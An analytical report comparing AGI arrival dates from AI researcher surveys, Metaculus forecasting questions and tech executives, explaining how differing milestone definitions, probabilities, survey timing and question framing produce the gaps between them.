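# AGI dates from researcher surveys, forecasting platforms and executives, compared on the same milestone

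## Three sources of AGI dates and the gap between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do the full range of human mental work about as well as people can, or better. Researchers, forecasters and company heads have given widely different dates for it. Some executives think AGI has already arrived, while one well-known survey answer falls in the next century. Part of the gap is real disagreement, and part exists because the field has no standard definition of AGI, so people are dating different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts with different timelines.

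The best-known researcher forecasts come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has repeated since 2016 with researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers collected from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The survey covered two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

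*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) draws on a newer ESPAI round, from December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). LEAP asked about timelines in April and May 2026, according to Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But reviews such as RAND's quote the 2023 dates, so those are the headline dates.

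The second source is the forecasting platform, a website where members enter probabilities for future events and revise them as news comes in. On Metaculus, about 1,900 people have forecast when the first "general AI system" will appear, defined there as a single system that passes a fixed list of tests, one of them robotic. The page is live and undated, but it lists a question about Italian gas storage on 15 May 2026 as resolved, so the figure in the table below dates from then or later.

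Executives give their dates in interviews and at product launches. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* converts to 2028 or 2029. A Chinese-language round-up from the same month, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AGI in 2026 to 2027 and that Elon Musk expects AI to overtake the smartest humans this year or next. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the September launch of the model GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", though he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). This was his personal view, and OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI (Horne, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

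| Who | Milestone | Date | Probability | When given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | HLMI: every task | 2047 | 50% | October 2023 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | FAOL: every occupation | 2116 | 50% | October 2023 |
| Platform forecasters (Metaculus) | "General AI": a fixed list of tests | November 2030 | 50% | mid-May 2026 or later |
| Demis Hassabis (Kanchwala) | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | none given | October 2026 |
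| Dario Amodei (程) | AGI; Amodei's own term is "powerful AI" | 2026 or 2027 | none given | reported October 2026 |
| Elon Musk (程) | AI that surpasses the smartest humans | 2026 or 2027 | none given | reported October 2026 |
| Greg Brockman (Siegler) | "The AGI era" | already here | none given | September 2026 |

The headline gap is the difference in years between two sources' best-known dates, whatever each date refers to. The researchers' HLMI date is about 16 years after Metaculus's date, and their FAOL date is about 85 years after it. Metaculus's date is roughly two years after Hassabis's. The whole table follows the familiar order, with executives first and researchers last, but Metaculus's place in the middle depends partly on which of its questions one quotes. Its median for a separate question about a "weakly general" AI system is September 2027, earlier than Hassabis's date for AGI.

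### Reading a date as a probability

A single year doesn't fully describe a forecast. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2060. Each of these is a cumulative probability, the chance that AGI arrives at any time up to that year, so the numbers can't fall as the years advance. Ana's 10th percentile is 2028, the year her cumulative probability reaches 10%, and her 50th percentile, or median date, is 2035. She could tell one journalist that AGI might be here by 2028 and another that she expects it around 2035 without having changed her mind.

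Ben gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2035. Averaging that with Ana's 50% gives 35%, so the pair's joint median date falls some years after Ana's.

Grace and colleagues did much the same on a large scale. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047, which is the survey's HLMI date. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) observes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so a survey date depends partly on the analyst's choices as well as on the respondents' answers.

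Metaculus publishes the spread of its forecasts next to the median. For the general AI question, the median is 2030, but forecasters give a one-in-four chance that the milestone arrives before April 2028 and the same chance that it arrives in October 2036 or later.

### Four ways to get a gap

Two AGI dates can differ because of the milestone, the probability attached to the date, when the question was asked, or who answered it. The ESPAI results include an example of each, which shows roughly how large these differences can be.

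The milestones "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and "full automation of labor" (FAOL) sound nearly the same, but their median dates in the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that the framing of the questions is a large part of the reason.

The probability attached to each date matters almost as much. The researchers' 50% date for HLMI is 2047, but their 10% date is 2027, the last year in Amodei's and Musk's ranges. None of the executives in the table attached a percentage to a date. If Amodei meant "this could well happen by 2027" and a typical researcher meant "this is as likely as not by 2047", they disagree less than the 20-year gap between their dates implies.

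The dates also depend on when people were asked. In the summer of 2022, researchers put HLMI at 2060. About fifteen months later, after the release of ChatGPT, they put it at 2047. Their estimate had moved by only one year in the six years before the 2022 survey. Forecasts on Metaculus shift faster still. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the platform's general AI median as 2033 in February 2026, while the platform's more recent page gives late 2030. The headline comparison is therefore rather unfair to researchers, whose dates in the table were collected three years before the executives'.

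Finally, the dates depend on who answers. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Within each round, the milestone, wording and month were the same for both groups, so the difference must come from the respondents' beliefs or how they read the question.

Besides these four, the form of a question can also change the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the probability of HLMI by fixed years, and the other half for the years when HLMI would reach fixed probabilities. The 50% date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing can shift dates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. A remaining gap of that size between two groups is therefore weak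 evidence that they disagree about AI, unless both groups answered the question in the same form.

The causes of a gap between dates also interact, so their separate contributions need not add up to the whole gap. Moving from a 10% date to a 50% date adds 20 years for HLMI (2027 to 2047) but 79 years for FAOL (2037 to 2116), so the number of years due to the choice of probability depends on the milestone.

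### Where milestones differ

Definitions of AGI vary in many ways, but six features do most of the work in separating one date from another.

1. Physical work. "Every task" takes in surgery and wiring a house, both of which Grace and colleagues also asked about separately. Hassabis's definition covers cognitive abilities only, so a system could meet it without hands.
2. Share of tasks. HLMI demands every task. OpenAI's charter, which Franzen quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), asks for "most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues complain that this leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most".
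3. Human standard. The machine may have to match a typical person, an average worker in the field, or the best experts alive. Sarma and colleagues list a milestone called "top human-expert dominating AI", which requires a system to equal or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.
4. Cost limit. HLMI and FAOL both require the machine to be cheaper than a human worker. A system that did a lawyer's job perfectly at ten times the lawyer's salary would fail both, yet it could pass under the charter's wording, which has no price in it.
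5. Ability to work alone. The ESPAI questions speak of "unaided machines" and the charter of "highly autonomous systems". Amodei's "powerful AI" must carry on by itself for days or weeks. A definition that consists of test scores may not require any of this.
6. Feasibility against adoption. Some milestones need only a working system, and others need people to use it. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". "Transformative AI", another term in the RAND review, means AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and nobody reaches that with a machine that stays in the laboratory.

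Sources that use the same term can still differ on these features. Sarma and colleagues at one point define HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", wording they take from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. This is a much lower bar than the ESPAI definition because it covers most professions instead of every task, uses a typical human as the standard instead of human workers in general, and sets no limit on cost. Anyone who applies the older definition to "HLMI by 2047" will think researchers are more pessimistic than they are.

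The milestones can't all be ranked from easy to hard, because one can be stricter than another in some respects and laxer in others. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, says the Metaculus general AI question is too strict because it requires robotics, and too lax because it doesn't test for long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight. A system could therefore pass the test without being able to do most remote jobs, or do most of those jobs but fail the robotics requirement.

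The RAND review divides feasibility and adoption more finely, into three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system with the ability first exists anywhere, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* is when firms have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working. *Societal transformation onset* is when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become measurable.

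The stages can be far apart. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delays for AI. Even so, they point out that a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

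As worded, HLMI and FAOL both belong to the capability stage. Sarma and colleagues' summary mistakenly describes FAOL as also requiring economic deployment, and some of the survey's respondents may have read the question that way too.

### The surviving share

The matched gap is the difference in years that remains when both dates refer to the same milestone at the same probability. Dividing it by the headline gap gives the surviving share:

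surviving share = matched gap ÷ headline gap

The share is 1 if matching the definitions leaves the gap unchanged, and 0 if the two sources agree once the definitions match. It is above 1 if mismatched definitions had hidden part of the disagreement, and below 0 if matching reverses the order of the two sources. Matching definitions does not correct for when each source was asked, so a matched gap can still include years that come only from comparing an old survey with a new interview.

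The share of the gap that remains after matching milestones depends heavily on which survey milestone one starts from. This comparison uses 2027 as the executive date because it is the later end of Amodei's range and fits his remark at Davos in January 2025, cited by Kanchwala, that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. The headline gap is then 20 years from HLMI and 89 years from FAOL. If matching left ten years between researchers and executives, a figure chosen only for illustration, half of the gap would remain when starting from HLMI, but only about 11% when starting from FAOL. Starting from HLMI would therefore make the dispute sound serious, while starting from FAOL would make it sound like confusion over terms, even though the evidence and the remaining disagreement are the same.

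The choice of executive matters far less. With Brockman's 2026, the two headline gaps are 21 and 90 years, and with the later of Hassabis's two years, they are 18 and 87. For the platforms, the headline gap is too small to be a stable denominator, because only three years separate 2027 from Metaculus's 2030. A matched gap of ten years would give a share above 3, and a revision of a year or two on the platform would change the share drastically. Such a share is informative only alongside the two dates behind it and the matched gap in years.

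## All tasks or all occupations: the milestones in the researcher surveys

Differences between respondents can't explain the 69 years between the HLMI and FAOL dates, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that some participants got the HLMI question and others got the FAOL question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, random assignment lets a survey of about 15 minutes cover more topics, and the people who get any one set of questions are still an unbiased sample of everyone who took part. In 2023 there were 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

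The key words in the definition of HLMI are "unaided machines" and "every task". Respondents are told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They are also told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

Respondents on the other path answer questions about individual occupations before the one about FAOL. They read that an occupation is "fully automatable" once machines meet the HLMI standard for it, with the same exception for jury service and the same instruction about feasibility. They forecast when this will be true of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable and forecast when that will happen. Finally, they forecast when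 full automation of labor will arrive, the point at which such machines "could be built" for every occupation. The questions do not tell them to assume that science continues undisturbed.

The two paths have led to very different dates in every round.

| Round | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Years between | HLMI, 10% | FAOL, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2025 | 2036 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 2029 | 2050 |
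| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 2027 | 2037 |

Grace and colleagues give the 2016 FAOL date as 2136 in their text but 2138 in an appendix. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, which Todd draws on. In its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts still described the results as "coming soon", and the 2023 pair of medians appears to be the latest it has published.

The FAOL date is much less stable than the HLMI date. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023, while the HLMI date never moved by more than 13 years. In 2023, researchers from the two conferences in the 2022 survey and researchers from the newly added venues gave FAOL dates about six years apart, but HLMI dates only about three months apart.

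The difference also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, so curve fitting didn't create it. Among respondents asked when each milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, the median answer was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 years away for FAOL. Among those asked for the probability within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The 10% dates look close in the table, but the median answers were five years away for HLMI and 40 years away for FAOL. The averaged FAOL curve reaches 10% much sooner than 40 years because a minority gave high probabilities for early years.

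The exact year 2116 deserves little weight. Half of the FAOL respondents gave no probability for any year after 2073, so their contribution to that date is extrapolated. Adamczewski also finds that for 2080 and 2100, one large group of fitted FAOL curves sits near 0% and another near 100%, so a date in the early 2100s represents neither group very well. The HLMI answers also vary widely, but they don't split into two groups like this.

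### Why the two dates should nearly coincide

A nurse's job includes taking blood, noticing when a patient is getting worse and calming frightened relatives. A machine that beats people at every task beats them at all of these, and at combining them over a shift, if that counts as a task. Grace and colleagues think of an occupation as a complex task, a set of tasks or something closely connected with one of these. The FAOL definition refers to an occupation as "the task". In an early post about the 2016 results, AI Impacts called all human occupations "presumably a subset of all tasks".

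If that is right, HLMI brings FAOL with it, and for any year *t*:

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

FAOL can't come later than HLMI, though it might come earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Yet survey respondents put FAOL later. When Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 data, the FAOL curve reached 20% in 2051, four years after the HLMI curve reached 50%. Respondents who forecast individual jobs also gave later dates for two of them, surgeon and AI researcher, than other respondents gave for machines that can do everything.

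Many respondents probably had no settled view, since only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive. But careless answers alone would scatter in both directions, and the difference has had the same sign and a similar size in three consecutive surveys. Something about the questions makes people give later dates for FAOL than for HLMI.

### Physical work and adoption

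While developing the survey, AI Impacts had people think aloud as they took it. Based on those sessions, Grace and colleagues suggest two possible misreadings in their January 2024 preprint, neither of which appears in the later journal version. Respondents may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or they may have thought FAOL required employers to adopt the machines.

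Other answers in the same survey count against the physical-work explanation, though it sounds plausible because robots lag behind software. If physical work were the main obstacle, respondents should have named plumbers and roofers as the last workers machines could replace. Instead, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Some of the healthcare jobs are physical, but most of the list is desk work. Respondents also expected machines to be able to replace surgeons before AI researchers.

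The forecasts for single tasks support the same conclusion. Respondents expected a machine to be able to fold laundry within ten years and wire a new house in 17, sooner than they expected one to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years). Some respondents may well have left physical work out of HLMI, but if researchers thought a machine could wire a house by 2040, physical work can't explain most of a gap that runs to 2116.

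The adoption reading has more support. The term "full automation of labor" suggests a change in an economy, while "high-level machine intelligence" suggests a machine. The questions were also worded differently. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked some respondents how likely it was that HLMI "exists" by a certain time, but how likely it was that full automation of labor "will happen". The instruction about feasibility appears at the start of the block on jobs, and the question about the last occupation includes a reminder, but the FAOL question doesn't.

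FAOL also doesn't require deployment, though readers of the results, including the RAND reviewers, have thought it does. An occupation is "automatable" if suitable machines "could be built", so the definition could be met while people still did every job, as long as machines could do each one better for less money. The cost condition may encourage the confusion, but it concerns what a machine would cost to use, which can be low before anyone buys one.

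Adoption still can't be the whole explanation. Respondents gave late dates for surgeons and AI researchers just after being told to ignore adoption, and before they had seen the phrase "full automation of labor". Also, anyone who read one question as asking about feasibility and the other about adoption would be forecasting that employers will keep paying people for about 70 years to do work that machines could do better and more cheaply. Laws and habits could delay automation that long in some occupations, but the typical employer would have a strong reason to switch.

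### The clause about disruption

Only the HLMI respondents assumed that nothing would badly disrupt science. A researcher who expected a war or a collapse in funding could therefore give an early date for HLMI and a late one for FAOL without contradiction.

It is possible to work out how much disruption this would take. Treat HLMI and FAOL as the same event, and let *d* be the chance that a major disruption comes first. Then:

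P(event by *t*) ≥ (1 − *d*) × P(event by *t*, if no disruption)

For 2051, the left-hand side is the FAOL figure, 20%, and the last term is the HLMI figure, which is at least 50% by then. So 1 − *d* can be at most 0.4, and respondents would have to expect a major disruption to science by 2051 with a probability of 60% or more. The raw medians for the next 20 years, 2% and 30%, would require at least 93%. AI Impacts didn't ask about this directly, but it would be surprising if most AI researchers expected such a disruption and nobody had noticed. The clause probably adds a few years at most, and only for people who read it closely.

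### Lists of jobs and narrow tasks

Respondents may answer the general question differently after thinking about particular jobs. Suppose a respondent considers 20 difficult occupations and gives each a 95% chance of being automatable by 2060. If the chances were independent, the probability that all 20 would be automatable by then would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Real chances aren't independent, because one advance in AI would help with many jobs at once, but the example shows how listing jobs can lower a respondent's estimate for "all". FAOL respondents have just considered such a list, which ends with the hardest job they can think of.

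Changes between rounds are consistent with respondents basing their FAOL date on the job they had just named. Among respondents who named years, excluding the most extreme answers, the average FAOL date came about 38 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and the date for the self-chosen last occupation came about 32 years closer. The date for retail salesperson moved by only three or four years, and the date for truck driver hardly moved. However, the margins of error are very wide (roughly 5 to 59 years for the last occupation), and a consistent respondent would move both dates together even without basing one on the other.

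The reverse explanation, that a few easy sample tasks made "every task" look easy and so led respondents to give earlier HLMI dates, can't be true of 2022. That year's questionnaire asked about HLMI in the first of seven parts and about the sample tasks in the fifth, yet 2022 had the widest gap of all, at 104 years. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions for 2023, so the sample tasks might have had an effect in that round.

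Respondents may also have read the word "task" narrowly, an explanation that doesn't depend on the order of the questions. In machine learning, a task is often a well-defined problem with a score, such as translating a text or labelling an image. A job also includes deciding what needs doing, noticing when the plan has failed and taking responsibility for the result. Someone who reads HLMI as "every benchmark-like problem" and FAOL as "everything people are paid for" could reasonably date them years apart. This reading would also explain why respondents gave later dates for single jobs than for "every task". The question about the last occupation can't explain that, because respondents had already dated the four named jobs when they reached it. The narrow reading also fits their choice of researchers, scientists and managers as the last occupations to be automated, since much of the work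 in those jobs is hard to specify in advance.

Even so, one result from 2023 suggests that some HLMI answers were hasty. Respondents put HLMI 24 years away, but those asked about solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, a well-defined task, put that 27 years away. The simpler explanation is that people asked about "every task" don't stop to think of the hardest one, though different people answered the two questions, and some may have thought that such a problem lies beyond human workers and so outside HLMI.

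Respondents therefore most likely date HLMI early because they picture ordinary, well-specified tasks. They most likely date FAOL late mainly because they have just pictured the job that is hardest to automate, and partly because of some confusion about adoption. This is a judgement from indirect evidence. A survey could test it by changing one feature of the questions at a time and assigning the versions at random.

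| Suspected cause | Change to the questions | Result if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Limit both to work done at a computer | The dates draw together |
| Adoption | Add to FAOL "whether or not anyone uses the machines" | FAOL moves earlier |
| Disruption clause | Attach it to both questions | FAOL moves earlier |
| List of jobs | Ask about FAOL with no jobs before it | FAOL moves earlier |
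| Narrow "task" | State that running a laboratory or a company is a task | HLMI moves later |

Asking the same people both questions would also help. Anyone who answered 2045 for HLMI and 2110 for FAOL could then explain what human workers would still be doing better in 2080. Some evidence of this kind may already exist, because the 2022 questionnaire has a box after each question where respondents could comment on how they interpreted it.

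### One curve from two questions

Adamczewski pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, treating them as responses to two wordings of a single question about when machines will be able to do all human work. The 2023 pool would otherwise be about 69% HLMI answers, so he resamples the FAOL answers to give each question equal weight. He then takes the median of the individual curves, whereas Grace and colleagues take the mean. The merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

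His reason is partly practical, since readers will remember one number whatever the authors do, and that number has nearly always been the earlier one. He looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. People who know the survey only from such articles have seen the result that makes researchers look closer to the executives. With the merged date, the headline gap to an executive date of 2027 would be 46 years.

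The merged curve assumes that both groups were forecasting the same event. If they were, the difference between their answers is noise from the wording, and pooling them is reasonable. Equal weights are then a natural choice, although nothing in the data shows that the two wordings are equally good. But if respondents took "task" to mean something narrower than a job, the groups were forecasting different events, and the average of their answers isn't a forecast of either. In that case, 2073 is too late for the milestone about tasks and too early for the one about occupations.

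Adamczewski acknowledges the objection and has only "moderate" confidence that merging is an improvement. He replies that Grace and colleagues already merge answers from people who named years with answers from people who gave probabilities, although those formats also produce different dates. Anyone who objects to all such merging would have to report four results instead of two. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the two formats share one definition of the milestone, while HLMI and FAOL have different definitions and may not describe the same event.

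His advice on presentation is easier to accept. He would report the range from 2048 to 2103 rather than a single year, and show how much respondents disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048. But for a comparison with executives or forecasting platforms, the two original dates are more useful than the merged median, which adds a third researcher date without a clear milestone.

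### Which milestone is nearer to AGI

Taken literally, both milestones are stricter than most definitions of AGI. "Every task" and "any occupation" allow no exceptions, so a single job that is hard to automate could delay FAOL for decades after machines had taken over nearly all other work. A researcher could therefore expect AGI in the looser sense of OpenAI's charter well before either survey date.

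HLMI is probably closer to AGI than FAOL is, given how respondents seem to have understood the questions. Like most AGI definitions, it describes what a machine can do, and a respondent who doesn't dwell on the hardest cases is in effect answering about most tasks. Its date also fits other forecasts of the time for AGI or similarly advanced AI. Grace and colleagues list several, including a 2023 Metaculus median of 2039, 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety and 2060 from the writer Holden Karnofsky. HLMI's 2047 falls among these, while FAOL's 2116 is 56 years later than Karnofsky's date.

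Respondents' views of their own fields also agree better with HLMI than with FAOL. Some respondents estimated how far their area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line, and the median area reached human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This support is rough because one area reaching human level is a long way from machines doing everything, and because most respondents thought progress had been speeding up.

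The case for using FAOL is that respondents may have read "task" narrowly. If they left out open-ended work when they dated HLMI, they were dating something less than AGI, because few people would call a system general if it couldn't hold a job. FAOL makes such work harder to overlook. This matters most for comparisons with Amodei, whose "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for weeks. Such a system could presumably do an AI researcher's job, which respondents expected later than HLMI. For this reason, the 20-year headline gap between HLMI and the executives' dates may be too small, even though HLMI's requirement that AI can do literally every task makes the gap too large.

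## What the forecasting platforms' AGI questions require

The survey milestones don't define what counts as a task, so respondents have to decide for themselves. Metaculus avoids this problem by listing tests that somebody could run. But a test can turn out easier or harder than the ability it stands for, so the forecast date for passing it may be earlier or later than the date an AI gains that ability.

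### The "weakly general" question

The Metaculus member Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier of the two main questions. A single system has to pass four tests:

1. Conversation. The system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the standard needed for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot award.
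2. Pronouns. The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of sentences such as "the jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too wide", where grammar alone doesn't reveal what "it" means.
3. School mathematics. Working from images of the pages, the system must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In 2016 that took a score of 600.
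4. A video game. The system must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays the AI commentator Ethan Mollick's count, by which only the game was left by February 2026. Mollick credits three different models with passing the other tests (GPT-4.5 the conversation, GPT-3 the pronouns and GPT-4 the SAT), but the question requires one system to do everything. That hardly matters for pronouns and school mathematics, which any leading model can now manage. It is less certain that a model has passed the conversation test. Metaculus administrators have pointed out that judges in past Loebner contests asked the chatbots Winograd-style questions, so fooling people in a friendly chat may not be enough. Metaculus still listed the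 question as open in July 2026.

The forecast depends partly on when someone tries to clear the last obstacle, *Montezuma's Revenge*. A program built only to play Atari games doesn't count, and the makers of general-purpose models have little commercial reason to spend 100 hours of play on a game from the 1980s.

### The "general" question

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has four tests. One of the two written tests uses multiple-choice questions, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, on subjects from law to mathematics. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, preserves an older wording that requires 75% in every subject and 90% on average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows that by February 2026 Metaculus required only the average. Leading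 models have scored above 90% since 2024. Under the old rule, one weak subject, or one subject with mistakes in its answer key, could have delayed the milestone.

The other written test requires 90% accuracy on the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises. Only the system's first program for each problem counts. Current models do much harder programming, so one will probably pass the test once somebody publishes a score.

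The remaining two tests are the serious obstacles. The first is a two-hour Turing test in which people can exchange text, images and audio, as in a messaging app. The judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour humans and to try to unmask the machine. The question sets no minimum number of judges the system must fool, and the administrators decide whether a test was good enough. Another Metaculus question about a long Turing test requires at least half the judges to rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

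A very capable system could fail the test for reasons that have little to do with ability. A judge might ask for something that the developer's rules forbid, and a polite refusal would reveal that the system is a machine. Answering a question on medieval Georgian law in four seconds would also reveal it. Passing would probably require a company to train a model to hide its abilities and imitate a person for two hours, and it isn't clear that any company would want to advertise such a model.

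The other obstacle is assembling a model car. Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, the system must build a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent kit, on its own. Such kits have many small parts, and an early mistake may not show up until much later. One satisfactory build is enough, so a system could still qualify after several failed attempts, but no known system has succeeded.

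The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or report its progress while building the car. This rules out a chatbot, a coding program and a robot controller loosely joined together. It also partly answers the objection that four narrow tests don't add up to general intelligence, though a company could still train one unified system mainly for these tests. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that the market's creator won't think the winning system deserves to be called AGI. The concern is reasonable, but the figure means little because only seven people had traded on the market.

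The "general" question also has no equivalent of the Atari test, so it doesn't directly test whether a system can learn an unfamiliar skill by practice. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, put such learning in their own ten-point list. According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the list includes mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Because only the "weakly general" question has the Atari test, a system could in principle meet the "general" criteria first. Forecasters evidently don't expect that, since they date general AI about three years later.

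### Who decides, and which date counts

The general question resolves on the first of three events: a direct demonstration of all four abilities, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system has them, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

The developers' statement has to address these criteria, so announcing "we have built AGI" without mentioning robots or Turing tests isn't enough. But a company that credibly says its system could build the car and pass the other tests may not have to demonstrate it. The question could therefore resolve before a public test and, if the developers are overconfident, before the system can actually do these things.

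The resolution date could also come well after the ability exists. It is the first date on which a talk, paper, press release or other public report describes the system and its capabilities. If a company finished a qualifying system in 2028 and kept it secret until 2030, the answer would be 2030, although "capability existence", in the RAND review's terms, would have come in 2028. Slow judging doesn't add to the delay. If the committee decides in 2032 that a system described in 2030 met the criteria, the answer is still 2030. But if nobody connects a leading model to a robot or arranges the Turing test, the committee may have no evidence to judge.

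Backdating may also explain why the July 2026 forecast for weakly general AI gave a one-in-four chance of a date before 23 September 2026. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing system already qualified and that only the documentation was missing.

### Compared with "powerful AI" and HLMI

The six features from the opening section show how different the general AI question is from the milestones that executives and researchers have dated.

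| Feature | Metaculus general AI | Powerful AI | HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | One model-car kit | No body needed | Every physical task |
| Share of tasks | Four tests | Most relevant fields | Every task |
| Human standard | Passes for a person; 90% on exam and coding questions | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner | Better than human workers |
| Cost limit | None | None stated | Cheaper than human workers |
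| Working alone | Long enough to build the kit | Days or weeks | Unaided on every task |
| Feasibility or adoption | A working system, publicly described | A working system | Feasibility |

A system could be general AI without being powerful AI, or the reverse, for the same reasons that 80,000 Hours criticizes the Metaculus question as both too strict and too lax. A system that designed a new vaccine after three weeks of independent work might be powerful AI and still be unable to build the car. One that passed all four tests without ever having an original scientific idea would meet only Metaculus's definition. A forecaster could expect either milestone first without contradiction, depending on whether they think robotics or research is harder for AI.

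HLMI is much broader, and machines that met it could certainly assemble a model car. The fit isn't perfect, because HLMI excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, and the Turing test is arguably one of those. HLMI could also consist of many separate machines, while Metaculus requires one system. These are small exceptions, though, and for nearly any realistic path:

P(general AI by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

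So a consistent forecaster's median date for HLMI should be no earlier than their median date for general AI. The difference could be large, because HLMI includes wiring old houses, caring for patients and running companies, and none of these is on the Metaculus list.

### How the Metaculus dates have moved

Saved copies of the Metaculus pages show how the forecast for general AI changed. The middle half of the forecast runs from the date by which general AI has a 25% chance of arriving to the date by which it has a 75% chance. The March 2026 figure comes from a second saved copy, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

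| Copy taken | Median date | Middle half | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | not shown | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | not shown | Longterm Wiki |
| Spring 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | Metaculus |
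| July 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |

The median moved more than three years later during 2025, then more than two years earlier within a few months in 2026. The July 2026 date is still seven months later than the February 2025 date, although looking only at 2026 would give the impression that forecasters are rapidly becoming more confident that AGI is near. The bigger change since late 2025 is in the spread, with the middle half narrowing from almost 17 years in October 2025 to less than nine in July 2026.

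The weakly general question followed a similar path. Around the start of 2025, Metaculus showed a median of December 2026. By October 2025 the median had slipped to October 2027, and in spring 2026 it reached June 2028, before moving back to September 2027 in July. Earlier changes were far larger. In July 2023 the median was January 2026, and The Decoder reported that it had been October 2042 about a year before.

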